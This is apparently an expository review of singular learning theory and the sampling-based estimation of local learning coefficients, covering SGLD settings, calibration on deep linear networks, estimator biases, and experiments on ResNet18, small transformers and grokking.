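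Varadarajan and colleagues find a similar formula for the attention head, λ = (2dk − k²)/2, which holds if the learned product of its two d × k matrices has full rank k and every change to this product affects the predictions. With d = k = 1, the formula gives 1/2, the same value as for the two-weight network. For d = 512 and k = 64, it gives 30,720. Half the number of parameters is 32,768, so a symmetry that exists at every setting of the weights lowers λ by only 6 per cent.

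Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, give exact values for a standard statistical model that explains p measured variables by k hidden factors. If the data really come from r factors, with r no larger than k, then for typical data

λ = (p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1))/4

For a three-factor model of ten variables, λ is 18.5 if there are three real factors and 12.5 if there are none. The BIC uses 18.5 in both cases, so it penalises the model too heavily when some of its factors are unnecessary.

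In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present an algorithm that finds the learning coefficient λ for any polynomial loss with two parameters. It plots each term of the polynomial as a point whose coordinates are the powers of x and y. It then takes the smallest convex region containing these points and everything above and to the right of them, and finds the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal enters this region. The learning coefficient is λ = 1/δ. For example, x²y⁴ has the single point (2, 4), so δ = 4 and λ = 1/4. These steps give the wrong answer, λ = 1, for (x + y)², so the algorithm first looks for better coordinates. With u = x + y, the loss is u², which gives δ = 2 and λ = 1/2. Using the algorithm on small networks with repeated weights, they found that λ can fall as layers are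 added.

λ is harder to calculate for networks with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation function. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound on λ for smooth activation functions. For networks with one input, the bound equals the known exact values. For example, a network with one input, two hidden tanh units and one output has four weights, and if the correct output is always zero, the bound gives λ = 2/3, far below d/2 = 2. With more inputs, the bound can be too high. For two linear layers of width ten and a target of rank 0, it gives 50, but the true value is 37.5.

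No one knows the exact learning coefficient λ of a realistic transformer or image classifier. Researchers have to estimate it by sampling, and they check the estimates on models whose λ is known.

### Does the limit apply to real networks?

The volume law and the free energy formula describe the limit as n goes to infinity with the number of parameters fixed, but real networks can have more parameters than training examples. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a pro-Bayesian essay, argues that the formula might not become accurate until the number of examples is exponential in the number of parameters. This is a worst case, and according to the essay, far fewer examples are often enough in other fields with similar guarantees.

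Its other objection is that λ depends on exact degeneracy. Consider the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². The quadratic term gives it λ = 1/2, but this term exceeds the quartic term only when |w| is below 0.01, where the loss is below about 0.00000002. At larger tolerances ε, the basin's width shrinks roughly as ε^(1/4), as it would for w⁴ alone. Since n examples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, a learner would need more than 50 million examples before the true λ described its behaviour.

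The same thing can happen with deep linear networks. For the two-layer network of width ten, λ is 47 if the target has rank 5. If the five missing singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) are 0.001 instead of zero, the target has rank 10 and λ is 50. The essay points out that singular values in real weight matrices tend to fall off gradually, as a power law, with no gap between large and negligible ones. It reports that setting the small ones to zero and applying the singular theory gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, but omits most of the calculation. The objection is to the exact limit, and the rate at which volume shrinks over a realistic range of tolerances is still meaningful. The essay recommends interpreting measurements as this rate.

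The theory also assumes that examples are independent, which neighbouring tokens in a text are not. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe the extension to dependent data as an open problem. The theory further assumes that all the best parameter settings give the same distribution. This holds automatically if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the theory's conditions are for real data. The standard assumptions don't directly cover ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink at zero and so is not analytic. However, these assumptions are sufficient conditions, and the conclusions may hold without them.

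### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, though some researchers hoped it would. Large networks can express many functions that fit the training data, and most of these functions generalize badly, yet training usually finds one that generalizes well. Classical theory already guarantees good generalization with unlimited data, so a new theory needs to explain why networks generalize from limited data. Skalse thinks the explanation must be that networks favour simple functions.

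A low λ doesn't guarantee a simple function. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. The learner satisfies the theory's assumptions, but its parameters are arranged so that it would favour a complicated polynomial over a simple one.

Lau and colleagues give a shorter example with the same moral. A model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

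w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a table of random values. Near w = 1, where the model computes f₁, the loss is quadratic and λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, where it computes f₂, the loss rises as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. If f₁ and f₂ differ by 1 in mean square, then at ε = 0.0001 the random table occupies 56 per cent of the parameter's range and the simple function about 0.1 per cent.

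They accept that λ measures how hard a function is for a given model to represent, and that a preference for low λ can't by itself explain a preference for simple functions. But they consider the example contrived. They suggest that the parameters of a real network act more like the source code of an algorithm than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so λ might track simplicity more closely there.

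In the comments on Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Lau's, said he thought the theory comes close to explaining how models with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The theory largely reduces this second question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data, which Murfet could not answer. Skalse agreed that this was the substance of his criticism and accepted that the reduction was relevant. He also called his own example pathological and thought that low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks.

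*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how parameters map to functions. The learning coefficient λ depends on this map, the data and the prior, and it determines a Bayesian learner's error on new data, λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. The objection is correct, but it doesn't answer Skalse's question, because the formula holds for large n and doesn't show which functions have a low λ.

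The exact values partly support the link with simplicity. Deep linear networks have lower coefficients for targets of lower rank, and the network with two tanh units has λ = 2/3 when the target is zero but λ = 2 when the target needs two distinct units. In both cases, a simpler target leaves more parameters free. These are small models in which simplicity is easy to define, so extending the pattern to transformers is a conjecture.

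### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train networks with SGD, which follows a single path through parameter space. The posterior's preference changes as n grows, whereas in ordinary training the dataset stays fixed and only the number of steps grows. Lau and colleagues note that the effect of λ on which solution a learner prefers has been rigorously proved only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also holds for SGD. Murfet considered this gap a bigger problem than Skalse did. In experiments by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, SGD found networks that generalized better than most networks that fit the same data, so the gap matters in at least some cases.

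Earlier theoretical work had linked SGD to the posterior only for minima without degenerate directions. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) extend the link to degenerate minima. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, with regions of low loss as the connected pores. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the start grows as the square root of time. In their experiments with small networks, the weights moved faster than this early in training and more slowly later.

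If the process settles within a region and the strength of the gradient term is set to 1, they calculate that the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to exp(−L_n(w)/D). The diffusion coefficient D depends on the local learning coefficient and on how freely SGD can move through the region. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−n·L_n(w)). SGD therefore behaves locally like a Bayesian learner with 1/D examples instead of n, and the two agree exactly if D = 1/n.

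The derivation assumes large batches, the same D in all directions and a constant learning coefficient across the region. It supports using a posterior at some adjusted temperature to describe the region around a trained network. It gives much less support to comparisons between distant basins, because D can differ between them and SGD may be unable to move from one to the other. The calculation of when the posterior switches from solution B to solution A assumes that the learner can compare both solutions, so it doesn't predict whether or when an SGD run would make the same switch.

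## Estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a realistic network by moving its parameters at random around their trained values, favouring low loss, and recording how much the loss rises on average. The estimates are accurate for large deep linear networks, where theory gives the true values. In other networks, the estimates depend on settings chosen by hand and can even be negative.

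### From free energy to an average loss

Lau and colleagues start from the leading terms of the free energy formula, applied to a small ball around the trained setting w₀:

F ≈ n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n

Solving for λ gives (F − n·L_n(w₀))/log n. But computing F requires integrating over the whole ball, which is far too hard for a large network.

A Gaussian factor, exp(−½γ|w − w₀|²), replaces the ball's hard boundary and makes parameters less likely the further they are from w₀. The localization strength γ controls how tightly the parameters concentrate around w₀. In a direction where the loss is constant, they spread with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 100.

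They also replace the integral with an average, using a result that Watanabe published in 2013. Suppose w comes from the distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − ½γ|w − w₀|²)

where β is the inverse temperature. With β = 1 this is an ordinary posterior, and a smaller β weakens the preference for low loss. At β = 1/log n, the average of n·L_n(w) matches F in its leading terms. Putting this average in place of F gives the estimator:

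λ̂ = nβ × [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w₀)]

For a million examples, β is 0.072 and nβ is about 72,400. If the sampled parameters have an average loss 0.001 above the loss at w₀, the estimated LLC is 72.

This works because of the volume law. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the density at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying this density by exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. The estimator therefore still has a loss tolerance, about λ/(nβ), which n and β now determine.

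Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, restate a theorem of Watanabe's for the version with a hard boundary. Under the theory's assumptions, the estimate is unbiased as n grows, and its variance is at most about λ/(2·log n). For λ = 50 and a million examples, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 1.3. The theorem does not cover the Gaussian version, because a Gaussian gives some weight to every point, however far from w₀. If γ stays fixed as n grows, minima that are far from w₀ but more degenerate will eventually dominate the average. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian version gives the same λ under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the conditions and the proof to future work.

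### Drawing the samples with SGLD

The average requires samples from a distribution over millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues draw them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011:

1. Start at w₀.
2. Draw a minibatch of training examples. Compute its loss L_B(w) and the gradient of that loss, and record the loss.
3. Replace w by w − (η/2)·[nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + √η·z, where η is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance one for every weight.
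4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of steps. The resulting sequence of parameters is called a chain.
5. Discard the losses from the early part of the chain, called the burn-in. Average the rest, subtract L_n(w₀) and multiply by nβ.

The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term moves them back towards w₀, and the noise spreads them out. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, because computing the gradient also produces the loss that is recorded.

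Using minibatches removes the formal guarantee that the samples come from the intended distribution. To check whether this matters, Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with a standard sampler that uses all the data at every step. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, the two gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. Both sets of samples go into the same formula, so this agreement doesn't show that the formula is accurate.

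### What the estimator gives in a quadratic basin

In a quadratic basin the estimate can be worked out exactly. Suppose the loss rises by ½μu² when the parameters move a distance u along an eigenvector with curvature μ. The sampling distribution along that eigenvector is then proportional to exp(−½(nβμ + γ)u²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average rise in loss is half of μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up all the directions gives

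λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

A direction adds almost ½ if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. The true λ counts ½ for every direction with positive curvature, however small. For three directions with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, the results are:

| Curvature μ | Contribution to λ | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution after multiplying the loss by 100 |
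|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the loss by 100 nearly doubles the estimate, even though λ stays the same because the scaling affects only the constant in the volume law. Lowering γ from 100 to 1 would have the same effect on the estimate, since only the ratio nβμ/γ matters.

The scale of a loss often depends on convention. Measuring a language model's loss in bits instead of nats multiplies it by 1.44, and summing the loss over a text's tokens instead of averaging it multiplies it by the number of tokens. Two estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same loss, on the same scale, with the same nβ and γ.

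The effect can be large in a network with many small curvatures. If a million eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁸ to 10², with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, the estimate is about 150,000. Multiplying the loss by 100 raises the estimate to about 250,000, while the true λ is 500,000 in both cases. The estimator thus counts directions whose curvature is above a cutoff, as one might with the Hessian's eigenvalues, except that the cutoff is gradual.

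The sampling estimate has an advantage over the Hessian because it doesn't need the basin to be quadratic. For a loss of w⁴, it gives the correct value of 1/4 when the pull toward the trained parameters is negligible, whereas the second derivative at the minimum is zero.

Unlike λ, the estimate can also change when the weights are rescaled, because the pull is equally strong on every weight. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², λ is ½ at every minimum. With nβ = γ = 1,000, the quadratic formula gives about 0.40 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). Furman and Lau report that the estimates become invariant to rescaling in ReLU networks if the sampler uses suitable step sizes for different weights.

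### Choosing the step size and the length of the chain

Lau and colleagues found the step size η to be the most important setting. The quadratic basin shows why. Each step removes a fraction

k = (η/2)(nβμ + γ)

of the displacement along an eigenvector and adds new noise. The spread along that eigenvector takes roughly 1/(2k) steps to get most of the way to its final value. The finite step also makes the final variance too large, by a factor of 1/(1 − k/2), and the chain diverges if k is above 2.

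With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and η = 0.0001, this takes about 9 steps in the direction with curvature 1 and about 90 in the direction with curvature 0.01. Raising the step size to 0.002 more than doubles the contribution of the steeper direction, and the chain diverges above 0.0036. The chain therefore needs a step size small enough for the steepest direction and enough steps for the flattest direction that matters.

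To detect steps that are too large, Lau and colleagues borrow a calculation from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. That algorithm proposes the same kind of step and then accepts or rejects it, with a probability that compensates exactly for the error of a finite step. They compute the acceptance probability for a fraction of the steps, without rejecting any, and recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average calls for smaller steps, and a higher one leaves room for larger steps. (Their text gives these two adjustments the wrong way round.)

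The chain should run until the recorded loss stops rising, and the average should include only losses from after that point. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise can mean the estimate is much too low. In most of their experiments, they discarded the first 90 per cent of the chain.

A short chain also imposes a curvature cutoff, which can be far higher than the one set by γ. Their estimates for ResNet18 used steps of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps, with γ = 1. For 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, so the pull alone would put the cutoff at a curvature of about 0.0002. But in the quadratic approximation, a direction needs a curvature of roughly 0.4 to reach most of its spread in 3,000 steps. Directions with curvatures between these two values contribute less than they would in a longer chain. For Hitchcock and Hoogland, a central open issue is what determines the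 region that such chains effectively explore.

The other two settings involve similar trade-offs. A larger γ keeps the chain near w₀, but if γ is too large, the pull overwhelms the loss gradient and the estimate no longer reflects the basin's shape. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10. A larger β lowers the cutoff, so the chain samples parameters with a loss closer to the minimum, but it also increases k, which requires smaller steps.

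### Calibration on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients are known exactly, provide the main test of the estimator. Lau and colleagues generated networks with random depths, widths and weights, and gave about half of the weight matrices a random, often lower, rank. They then used each network to label random inputs, so that its own weights were a minimum with a known coefficient. They tuned the sampler once for each size of network:

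| Approximate number of parameters | Step size | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range. They were about as accurate when Lau and colleagues first trained the network with SGD and used the trained parameters as w₀, as one has to do in practice. Some chains diverged and produced no estimate. The formula gives the lowest LLC among all the global minima, while the experiment measured the LLC at one of them, so the theoretical values are not an exact benchmark. Lau and colleagues expect the difference to be small.

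The test conditions were favourable. The labels contained no noise, and the input values ranged from −10 to 10, which makes the loss steep compared with the pull of γ = 1. The reduced matrices also had exactly the chosen rank, unlike typical weight matrices in real networks. The results show that SGLD can measure exact degeneracy in very large models, but they are weaker evidence of how it performs on networks with many directions near the cutoff.

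Hitchcock and Hoogland turned this test into a benchmark for samplers. They used 100 networks in each of four sizes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with one chain of 50,000 steps per network. Besides SGLD, they tested two samplers that add momentum and two that adapt each weight's step size using methods from the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam. The RMSProp version divides each weight's step size by a running estimate of its gradient's usual size, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps.

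Every sampler had an average relative error of about zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clear for networks with at least a million parameters and less clear at 100,000.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to notice. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to values orders of magnitude larger than d/2, the largest possible value of λ. The Adam version's estimates get worse gradually, so a user who doesn't know the true value could miss the problem. In a four-layer language model, RMSProp also gave more consistent estimates for an attention head than plain SGLD. Urdshals and colleagues use a sampler of this kind for transformers.

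For many applications, it is enough to know which of two networks has the higher LLC. The benchmark therefore also measured the share of network pairs that each sampler ordered correctly. The adaptive samplers did better on this measure too, and they ordered networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values. But the networks in each group differed greatly in depth and width (the largest had between 2 and 40 layers), so many pairs were probably easy to order. Two checkpoints of the same network could be much harder to order.

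### Negative estimates

The LLC is never negative, but its estimate is negative whenever the sampled parameters have a lower average loss than w₀. This happens when w₀ isn't a minimum, because the sampler then moves downhill. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the effect for a loss that is an exact slope with gradient g and no curvature. The estimate is then

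−(nβ)²|g|²/γ

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a gradient of length 0.01 contributes −1 to the estimate. If this gradient lay along the flat direction of the three-direction example, the estimate would fall from 0.5 to −0.5. With γ = 1, the gradient would contribute −100.

Cai measured this in five small classifiers of handwritten digits. After one epoch of training, the estimates averaged −3,161. They became positive between epochs 8 and 9 and reached 253 at epoch 40. The slope may still affect a positive estimate, because a negative contribution may be cancelling part of a larger positive one. This is a problem when tracking the LLC through training, because most checkpoints are not minima.

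Lau and colleagues note that estimates can be negative even at a true local minimum, if the chain reaches a region of lower loss. Smaller steps or a shorter chain make this less likely, but the chain may then explore too little of the basin. A larger γ also helps, but it raises the cutoff. In pathological cases they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps with a longer chain. In the ResNet18 experiments they removed negative and diverged estimates by hand, and they say these were too rare to change the curves.

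### Why there is no guarantee of convergence

Chains diverge because a gradient that grows quickly with distance from the minimum can make a step overshoot. For the loss w⁴ with nβ = 1,000 and η = 0.0001, a step without noise takes w to w − 0.2w³. From w = 4, the chain goes to −8.8, then about 127, then about −414,000. Any chain that starts beyond 3.2 also diverges. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so an endless chain would eventually pass 3.2. But typical samples lie within about 0.2 of the minimum, so a chain of practical length would almost never do so.

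Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the known convergence theorems for SGLD don't apply to deep linear networks. These theorems require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, or impose a similar condition. The loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so the condition fails when M is 2 or more. Hitchcock and Hoogland think a theory of local convergence could explain why the estimates are still accurate, but no one has proved such a result.

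With a constant step size, even a chain that doesn't diverge samples from a slightly wrong distribution. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that the estimator is therefore likely to be biased by an amount that depends on the step size, however long the chain. For a single weight with a quadratic loss, where the correct value is 0.5, Cai calculates that the estimate should be 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at double that step size. The measured values were 0.528 and 0.555.

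The sampler may also bias the estimate by drifting towards more degenerate regions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that, for small step sizes, SGLD drifts along a set of minima towards its more degenerate parts, and that the drift becomes extremely strong near those parts. For the loss x²y⁴ at the point (0, 0.1), a pull of γ = 100 towards that point does not stop the sampled values of y from reaching the more degenerate minima at y = 0. As nβ grows, the estimate then approaches 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2.

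### Settings that don't carry over

Without a guarantee, researchers have to tune the sampler for each model and judge from the loss curves whether it has worked. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that this can take a lot of resources, and that convergence is hard to check when no one knows the true coefficient.

Published settings vary widely. The five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, γ of 1 or 5, and 400 to 2,000 steps. Tuning is reasonable because different models need different steps, but each choice also moves the cutoff, so estimates with different settings don't measure quite the same thing. For this reason, Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler once for each set of ResNet18 experiments and then kept its settings fixed.

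Sampler settings chosen for one model can fail on another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) applied settings chosen for a network with GELU units to one with squared ReLU units. The estimate for the whole network was 157 ± 57. Sampling only the weights of one MLP block gave 147 ± 2, but sampling a single inactive unit gave a negative number, and no setting corrected it. Directly measuring how steeply the loss rose in one direction, without random sampling, gave a coefficient of 1/6 for that direction.

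### Estimators that avoid the loss at the centre

The negative estimates come from subtracting the loss at w₀, which several other methods avoid. Watanabe's own method samples at two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂. At inverse temperature β, the average of n·L_n(w) is about λ/β above its minimum, so dividing the difference between the two averages by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂ gives an estimate of λ. In 2019, Toru Imai proposed estimating λ from the variance of the loss. The gamma distribution that gives a mean excess loss of λ/(nβ) has a variance of λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also gives λ. This method needs no reference loss because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance.

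Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, keep the subtraction but change what they subtract. They average the predicted probabilities of many parameter settings drawn from the ordinary posterior, and use the loss of these averaged predictions on the training data. They compared the three methods on a model that fits a mixture of two Poisson distributions to data from only one, for which λ is 0.75. With 750 data points, the estimates over repeated datasets were:

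| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe, β of 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Watanabe, β of 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.0075 |
| Imai | 0.754 | 0.017 |
| Takio and Suzuki | 0.758 | 0.0043 |

All the means are close to 0.75, and the new method's estimates vary least. Takio and Suzuki attribute this to its larger denominator. Their method divides by log n, which is 6.6 here, whereas Watanabe's method divides by 2.2 for the closer pair of temperatures and so magnifies random errors more.

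Imai's method is also sensitive to occasional bad samples. In one run on a mixture of four Gaussians, where the true λ is 1.25, the sampler briefly went wrong and Imai's estimate rose to 4.07, compared with 1.59 for the new method. Imai's method is more sensitive because it uses a variance, which an outlier affects in proportion to the square of its distance, while the new method uses an average, which an outlier affects only in proportion to its distance.

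These tests used small statistical models and samplers that use all the data. Takio and Suzuki didn't test a neural network or compare their method with subtracting the loss at trained parameters. Their method needs samples at both β = 1 and β = 1/log n, and has to average predictions for every training example, which would add computation for a large network.

### Correcting the variance for minibatch noise

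Cai adapted Imai's method to neural networks, where the loss on a minibatch differs by chance from the loss on the full dataset. This noise adds to the variance that the method measures, and because the method multiplies that variance by (nβ)², even a small amount of noise matters. Cai evaluates each sampled parameter setting on several independent minibatches. The losses at a given setting differ only because of noise, so Cai estimates the noise variance from these differences and subtracts it from the total variance.

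Cai tested the correction on the losses u² and u²v², both of which have λ = ½. To imitate minibatches, Cai added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each evaluation and averaged 64 evaluations per setting, with nβ = 10,000:

| Method | Estimate for u² | Estimate for u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus the true minimum | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Average loss minus the lowest loss observed | 11.0 | 11.0 |
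| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, corrected for noise | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The noise adds 6.25 to the uncorrected variance, more than ten times the quantity of interest. Using the lowest observed loss as a reference fails as badly, because the lowest of many noisy values is usually too low. The corrected variance is close to what theory predicts at this nβ and step size.

For u²v², even perfect sampling would give only about 0.43, because the logarithm in its volume law makes the estimate approach ½ very slowly. By Cai's formula, nβ would have to be about 10⁴¹ for the estimate to reach 0.49, with the same pull centred where the two lines of minima cross.

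In the digit classifiers, the correction changed the apparent course of training. The averages over the five networks were:

| Epoch | Average loss minus loss at w₀ | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in every network while the corrected variance rose, so using Imai's method without the correction would have given the wrong trend. At epoch 40, minibatch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance.

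The corrected variance is still not a reliable estimate of the LLC away from a minimum. A pure slope contributes +(nβ)²|g|²/γ to it, the same amount as before but with the opposite sign. The value of 1,385 after one epoch may therefore reflect how steep the loss was rather than the network's complexity. This error is harder to notice because a slope no longer makes the estimate negative.

The two methods also differ at a minimum if some curvatures are near the cutoff. In a quadratic basin, the variance method gives ½ Σ [nβμ/(nβμ + γ)]², which is 0.42 for the three-direction example, while the average gives 0.50. Both are too low, since the true λ is 1, but a gap between them is a sign that the estimate hasn't reached its limit. Directions with curvature near the cutoff, a remaining slope, and the finite step size could each account for part of the difference between 373 and 228 at epoch 100.

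Cai repeated the measurements with the sampler's range set to half, twice and four times its original value. The corrected variance fell early in training and rose later in 19 of 20 combinations of network and range, but the average late rise varied from 5.5 to 101. All five networks had the same design and were trained on the same task. Cai treats the result as a measurement at a chosen scale, and calls it a learning coefficient only if the network is at a minimum and nβ is large enough for the limit to apply.

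## What the coefficient shows about whole networks

Researchers have used estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) to compare networks trained in different ways, to follow training over time and to predict how much compression a network can withstand. The estimates tend to move in the expected direction. But they also vary with the training loss, the size of the weights and ordinary curvature, so what each result shows depends on whether the experiment controlled for these.

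### Training settings and test accuracy in ResNet18

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Runs with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum had a lower LLC and higher test accuracy. The learning rate and batch size runs used no momentum, but repeating them with momentum led to very similar conclusions. Runs with a stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, also had a lower LLC.

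They interpret only the relative values. Nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet18, so there is nothing to calibrate the estimates against, and an estimate of 200 can't be read as 400 effective parameters. If two runs differ only in batch size and the sampler's settings are the same, the errors in the two estimates may be similar, unless changing the batch size also changes the error.

The training loss was near zero in most runs, so large differences in training loss do not explain the pattern. Small differences could still matter, because under cross-entropy loss the curvature keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, even after the loss looks like zero on a plot.

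The comparison did not hold weight norm (the overall size of the weights) or curvature fixed. An L2 penalty shrinks the weights, and a higher learning rate lowers the largest curvature at which gradient descent is stable. Small curvatures contribute less to the estimate, so it could fall even if the true coefficient stayed the same. Urdshals and colleagues call these experiments a "sanity check" on the estimates, and the experiments support little more than that.

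### Stages in the training of small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the LLC during training instead of comparing finished networks. Their language model had about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLPs. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They found that the LLC curve changed when new linguistic abilities appeared, and used the curve to judge when certain circuits, or groups of cooperating components, began to form.

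A language model's loss falls as it learns, so the loss was not held constant. The LLC and the loss often change together. Lau and colleagues cite an earlier study of a small model in which the training loss went down in steps while the LLC went up in steps. A rise in the LLC could therefore mean that a new structure has formed, or it could be a more general effect of fitting the data better. To show that the LLC adds information, one would have to find a change that appears in the LLC but not in the loss curve. Weight norm and curvature also change during training, and matching the timing of events does not control for either.

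### Memorising and generalising solutions in modular addition

Grokking comes closer to holding the loss constant, because the network fits its training data long before it generalizes. In a 2023 hackathon project, Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC of networks trained on modular addition. The most detailed account is now *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026).

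The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 53, for example, 50 + 10 gives 7. There are 2,809 possible pairs, and the network was trained on 40 per cent of them. It multiplied the input by one matrix, squared each of 1,024 hidden values and multiplied the result by a second matrix. Cullen and colleagues trained it with squared-error loss and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

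Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The LLC rose, then fell as validation accuracy increased sharply. Cullen and colleagues computed the LLC only from the training data, yet its curve closely resembled the validation loss curve. They interpret the fall as a move from a complicated solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises.

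They also measured the trace of the Hessian, using Hutchinson's method with 100 random vectors. The trace and the LLC followed each other closely until the end of grokking, and both peaked before the network generalized, so the LLC added little information beyond the trace during the transition. After grokking ended, the LLC continued to fall until it levelled off, while the trace started to rise.

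Cullen and colleagues take the later divergence as evidence that curvature is not a complete measure of complexity. The divergence does show that the trace is incomplete, but it can occur even in an exactly quadratic basin. Suppose ten directions with curvature 1 become five directions with curvature 3 and five flat ones. The trace rises from 10 to 15, but with their sampler settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 5), the estimated LLC falls from 4.3 to 2.4, because it depends more on how many directions are curved than on how strongly they curve. The number of Hessian eigenvalues above a suitable cutoff would also fall.

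The divergence may also explain part of a disagreement with Fan and colleagues, who found that basin volume shrank during grokking. They measured volume with plain random rays, whose length depends mostly on the trace. If the trace rises after a network has generalized, these rays get shorter even as the LLC falls.

Squared-error loss avoids one problem with the ResNet18 results, since its curvature doesn't vanish as a classifier becomes more confident. But the experiment measured curvature without controlling for the loss, which was not fixed during the transition even though training accuracy was constant. It also didn't control for weight norm, and weight decay was acting on the weights throughout.

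### What the formulas predict for the two solutions

Cullen and colleagues also derive the LLC of such networks mathematically. For the generalising solution, they consider how many independent ways each hidden unit can change the function. With p = 53, a unit has 106 incoming and 53 outgoing weights. Scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing ones down leaves the function unchanged, so 158 of the 159 directions count. For K hidden units in general position, the coefficient is

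λ = ½K(3p − 1)

which is 80,896 for K = 1,024. For the memorising solution, they assume that the first matrix stays at its random initial values and only the second one learns. The coefficient then lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, or between about 2,783 and 27,136.

Under their account of grokking, the generalising solution should have the lower coefficient, but in these values it has the higher one. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula treats the first matrix as fixed while the generalising formula lets both matrices vary.

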